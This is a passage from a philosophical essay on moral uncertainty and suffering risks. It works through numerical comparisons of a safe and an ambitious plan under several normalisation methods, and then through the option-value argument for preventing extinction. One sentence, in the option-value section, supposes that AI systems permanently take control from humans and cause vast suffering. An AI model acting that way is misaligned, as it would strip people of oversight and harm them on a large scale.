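Almost all of that margin comes from the −10,000 on the ceiling-only view. If she gave that view a probability of only 1 in 5,000 and split the rest evenly between the other two, the safe plan would still win. But if the dystopia were mild enough to score −3 on the ceiling-only view, the ambitious plan would come out slightly ahead.

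A deeper problem is that this average assumes the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally on every view. Extinction scores 0 and the best future scores 1 on every view only because we set the scales that way. Doubling all the scores on one view would double its influence on the average without changing which gambles are better on that view.

She could instead assume that the difference between the worst and best futures matters equally on every view. She then divides each view's scores by that difference, which is 2 for the unbounded view, 2 for the view with a ceiling and a floor, and 10,001 for the ceiling-only view. The safe plan scores 0.025, 0.385 and 0.00008, for an average of 0.137. The ambitious plan scores 0.3, 0.3 and −0.1, for an average of 0.167. On this assumption, she should choose the ambitious plan.

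Her beliefs about the three views and the plans themselves have not changed. The ceiling-only view almost entirely determined the first average because its worst future is so far below zero. In the second, its range is scaled down to match the others, so the dystopia's low value on that view lowers the ambitious plan's score by only a tenth of a point.

### Other ways to set the scale

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject both methods because both depend on how big the universe is. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe is more than a billion times bigger than they had thought. On an unbounded view, this makes the best feasible future more than a billion times better. If that future must still score 1, anything of a familiar size, such as a million happy lives, scores less than a billionth of what it did before. Someone using either method would then have had to give the unbounded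 view almost no influence over ordinary decisions because of a discovery in astronomy, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find absurd.

They consider two other approaches more plausible. One is variance normalisation, which starts from estimates of how likely different futures are and sets the scales so that value varies equally widely on every view. The main argument for it is that it treats the views fairly, since none of them has higher stakes than the others in general. On their figures, the safe plan then comes out only slightly better than the ambitious one.

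The other approach compares the views in pairs. On both the unbounded and the ceiling-only view, suffering adds up without limit, so we can assume the worst future is equally bad on both and scores −10,000. Good futures have the same scores on both views with a ceiling, so we can leave those scores as they are. The best future then has to score 10,000 on the unbounded view, and common-sense utopia scores 1. The averages are now about 167 for the safe plan and 1,667 for the ambitious one.

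| What is equal on every view | Safe plan | Ambitious plan | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from extinction to the best future | 0.53 | −333 | Safe |
| Distance from the worst future to the best | 0.137 | 0.167 | Ambitious |
| Distance from the worst future to extinction | 0.273 | 0.367 | Ambitious |
| Judgements the views share, taken in pairs | 167 | 1,667 | Ambitious |

Scores are comparable only within a row. One attraction of the pairwise method is that it gives common-sense utopia nearly the same score on all three views (1, 0.8 and 0.8). The views then agree about a future of a size we can more or less imagine and diverge about futures on a cosmic scale. But the method also gives the unbounded view by far the highest stakes, so that view mostly determines the result. Someone who doubts the unbounded view because it recommends reckless gambles will not want it to determine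 her choice whenever a gamble is large enough.

Even if she knew exactly how many people would live in each future and what their lives would be like, she wouldn't know which method is right. She would still have to decide how much a difference on one theory counts against a difference on another. The theories don't settle this either, because each one ranks futures without comparing its stakes with those of its rivals. Making the ranges equal relies on an idea of fairness between theories, while comparing theories in pairs relies on a judgement about which values they share. Both are normative premises, and the choice between the plans depends on them. The same difficulty arose with the human and the two elephants, over whose pain to use as the unit.

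One way to avoid a common scale is to count each view as a vote, weighted by how likely the view is to be true. The safe plan then wins by two to one. But this method leaves out how much better one plan is than the other, and whether to leave that out is also a moral question.

A moral rule against imposing risks, like Knutsson's, might also settle the choice without any averaging, unless a great enough benefit can override it.

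### Does everyone want to avoid the dystopia?

Advocates of work on s-risks often try to avoid these disputes by arguing that nearly every moral view opposes suffering when all else is equal, so people with different views can agree on preventing vast amounts of it.

We can test this by replacing the ambitious plan's 10% chance of dystopia with an extra 10% chance of extinction. The plan now has a 70% chance of the best future and a 30% chance of extinction. It scores 0.7 on all three views, up from 0.6, 0.6 and −999.3, so the change is an improvement whichever view is right. We can conclude this without knowing how likely each view is or putting the views on a common scale.

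After this change, the safe plan is still slightly better on both views with a ceiling, at 0.77 against 0.7. But all four methods in the last table favour the ambitious plan, including the one that counted decisively against it before. People who want an ambitious future therefore have their own reason to reduce s-risks, because the chance of dystopia makes their plan unacceptable to so many others.

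Now suppose that removing the chance of dystopia also lowers the chance of the best future. On the unbounded view and the view with a ceiling and a floor, the change is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by less than 10 percentage points. On the ceiling-only view, even lowering it from 70% to zero would be worthwhile, because certain extinction scores 0 and the original plan scores −999.3. A person who cares only about scientific and artistic achievement might not accept any reduction. People with these different views can all agree that suffering is bad and still disagree about almost every trade that lowers the chance of the best future.

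The common-ground argument therefore supports avoiding s-risks when doing so sacrifices nothing else of value, or so little that every view still favours it. It doesn't support prioritising s-risk reduction over other goods. MacAskill says that s-risks deserve to be taken seriously and might be the top priority on some values, but he suspects that work on making good futures better is generally more important. This is partly because he expects that missing opportunities to create good things will be more common than creating bad ones, and partly because s-risks are hard to reduce.

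### Agreement about bads and disagreement about goods

A stronger argument, from DiGiovanni, is that reducing s-risks may be a person's best option under moral uncertainty, even if it isn't the top priority on the view she finds most likely. He reasons that most moral views hold that severe suffering should be prevented, but they differ on what is positively valuable.

*No Easy Eutopia* contains many examples of the second kind of disagreement. A universe of "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or freedom may be ideal if only experience matters, and nearly worthless if those other things matter too. Some environmentalists might want to leave most of the cosmos as a nature preserve, which a total utilitarian would see as an almost complete waste.

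To see why this might justify a sacrifice, suppose that ten theories are equally likely and the worst future scores −1 on all of them. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of producing a future that scores 1 on one theory and 0 on the other nine. That chance adds 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 to the plan's expected score, while its 10% chance of dystopia subtracts 0.1, so the plan is slightly worse than extinction. If all ten theories gave the good future a score of 1, the plan would score 0.6. Disagreement about goods makes the chance of success much less valuable but leaves the dystopia just as bad, so it becomes worth giving up the whole chance of success to avoid the dystopia.

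Unlike the common-ground argument, this one supports making a sacrifice. But the calculation puts the ten theories on a common scale, the step that caused the earlier problems. It also assumes that whoever controls the future will pursue a single ideal, but with billions of galaxies to share, people with different values might each get most of what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention trade and compromise as one way to reach a good future even if people never agree about what is good.

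People also disagree about which things are bad. The same essay lists what different groups see as moral catastrophes today, including the more than 70 million abortions each year, sex before marriage, species loss and capitalism. Many people regard at least one of these as harmless or good. Far more people agree that extreme, involuntary suffering by innocent victims is bad, but they may still disagree about who can suffer, and so about whether anything bad is happening to a trillion digital workers.

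The Center on Long-Term Risk makes a related argument using a parliament of moral views like the one Tomasik imagines, in which more likely views get more seats. It argues that reducing suffering should get many votes, because it is a strong concern on many views, and that s-risks should therefore get significant resources. This supports giving up other goods, since money and researchers devoted to s-risks aren't available for other work, but it doesn't support giving s-risks absolute priority. Their share of resources should depend on how many seats the suffering-focused views get and what the other members want in return.

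The Center also thinks that people who care mainly about suffering should compromise with those who want humanity to have a great future. It compares preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets, some of which lead to wonderful futures and others to terrible ones. It suggests that people who care mainly about suffering should work to minimize the number of terrible tickets instead of trying to stop their neighbours from buying tickets. Our change to the ambitious plan is a compromise of this kind.

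### Keeping the option open

Moral uncertainty can also seem to favour survival. Extinction is irreversible, but if humanity survives, later generations can think more carefully and stop expanding, or even choose to die out, if they conclude that the future will be bad. According to the option-value argument, we should therefore prevent extinction now and leave the moral questions to wiser descendants. If the argument works, even somebody who thinks suffering is probably far more important than happiness should put survival first.

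The usual reply is the title of an online essay, *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*. Suppose that, if humanity survives, there is an 80% chance that careful and compassionate people will control the future and a 20% chance that cruel or indifferent beings will. The compassionate people could choose to stop, but they would rarely need to, because a future they controlled would probably be fairly good. If cruel or indifferent beings were in control, they would need to stop but wouldn't want to. The essay quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who conclude that the option is worth little because most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents.

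DiGiovanni adds that good intentions may not be enough. If people settle distant stars before they have finished thinking about morality, the distances between their civilisations could make it very hard to coordinate on anything, including preventing suffering. If AI systems permanently take control from humans, humans will lose the option of preventing suffering, and those systems may cause s-risks themselves.

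The reply weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. In a passage quoted in the same essay, Gloor grants that option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, though not overwhelmingly so. Some suffering might remain even in a well-run future, and later generations could reduce it. They might also discover that the worst risks come from failing to act, for instance because other suffering beings need their help. This would be a reason to want those generations to exist.

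One commenter on the essay doubts that careful reflection would make human-controlled futures safe. Many people believe in harsh retribution, and some would accept an enormous risk of suffering for enormous benefits. If they kept these values, even long reflection might end in a deliberate decision to take that risk.

The option value argument gives us some reason to put effort into survival that could have gone to reducing s-risks, and the reply gives us reason not to put all of it there. Neither shows how to divide the effort, which depends on how likely a compassionate future is, how much people can influence it, and how we weigh happiness against suffering. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* recommends putting some resources into improving the future in case humanity survives. It doesn't recommend making extinction more likely.

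Option value can also change the choice between the two plans. So far, common-sense utopia has been permanently confined to our solar system. Suppose instead that its citizens could later decide to settle the galaxies, and had at least a 62% chance of eventually reaching the best future, with no chance of dystopia. The safe plan would then score more than 0.6 on the unbounded view and be better than the ambitious plan on all three views. *Better Futures* proposes aiming for a condition like this, which MacAskill calls viatopia. It is a society in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, people with many moral outlooks can flourish, and major decisions remain open until people have thought them through.

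But citizens who are free to settle the galaxies could make terrible mistakes there. On the ceiling-only view, the safe plan would be no better than extinction if common-sense utopia had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of eventually turning into the worst feasible future.
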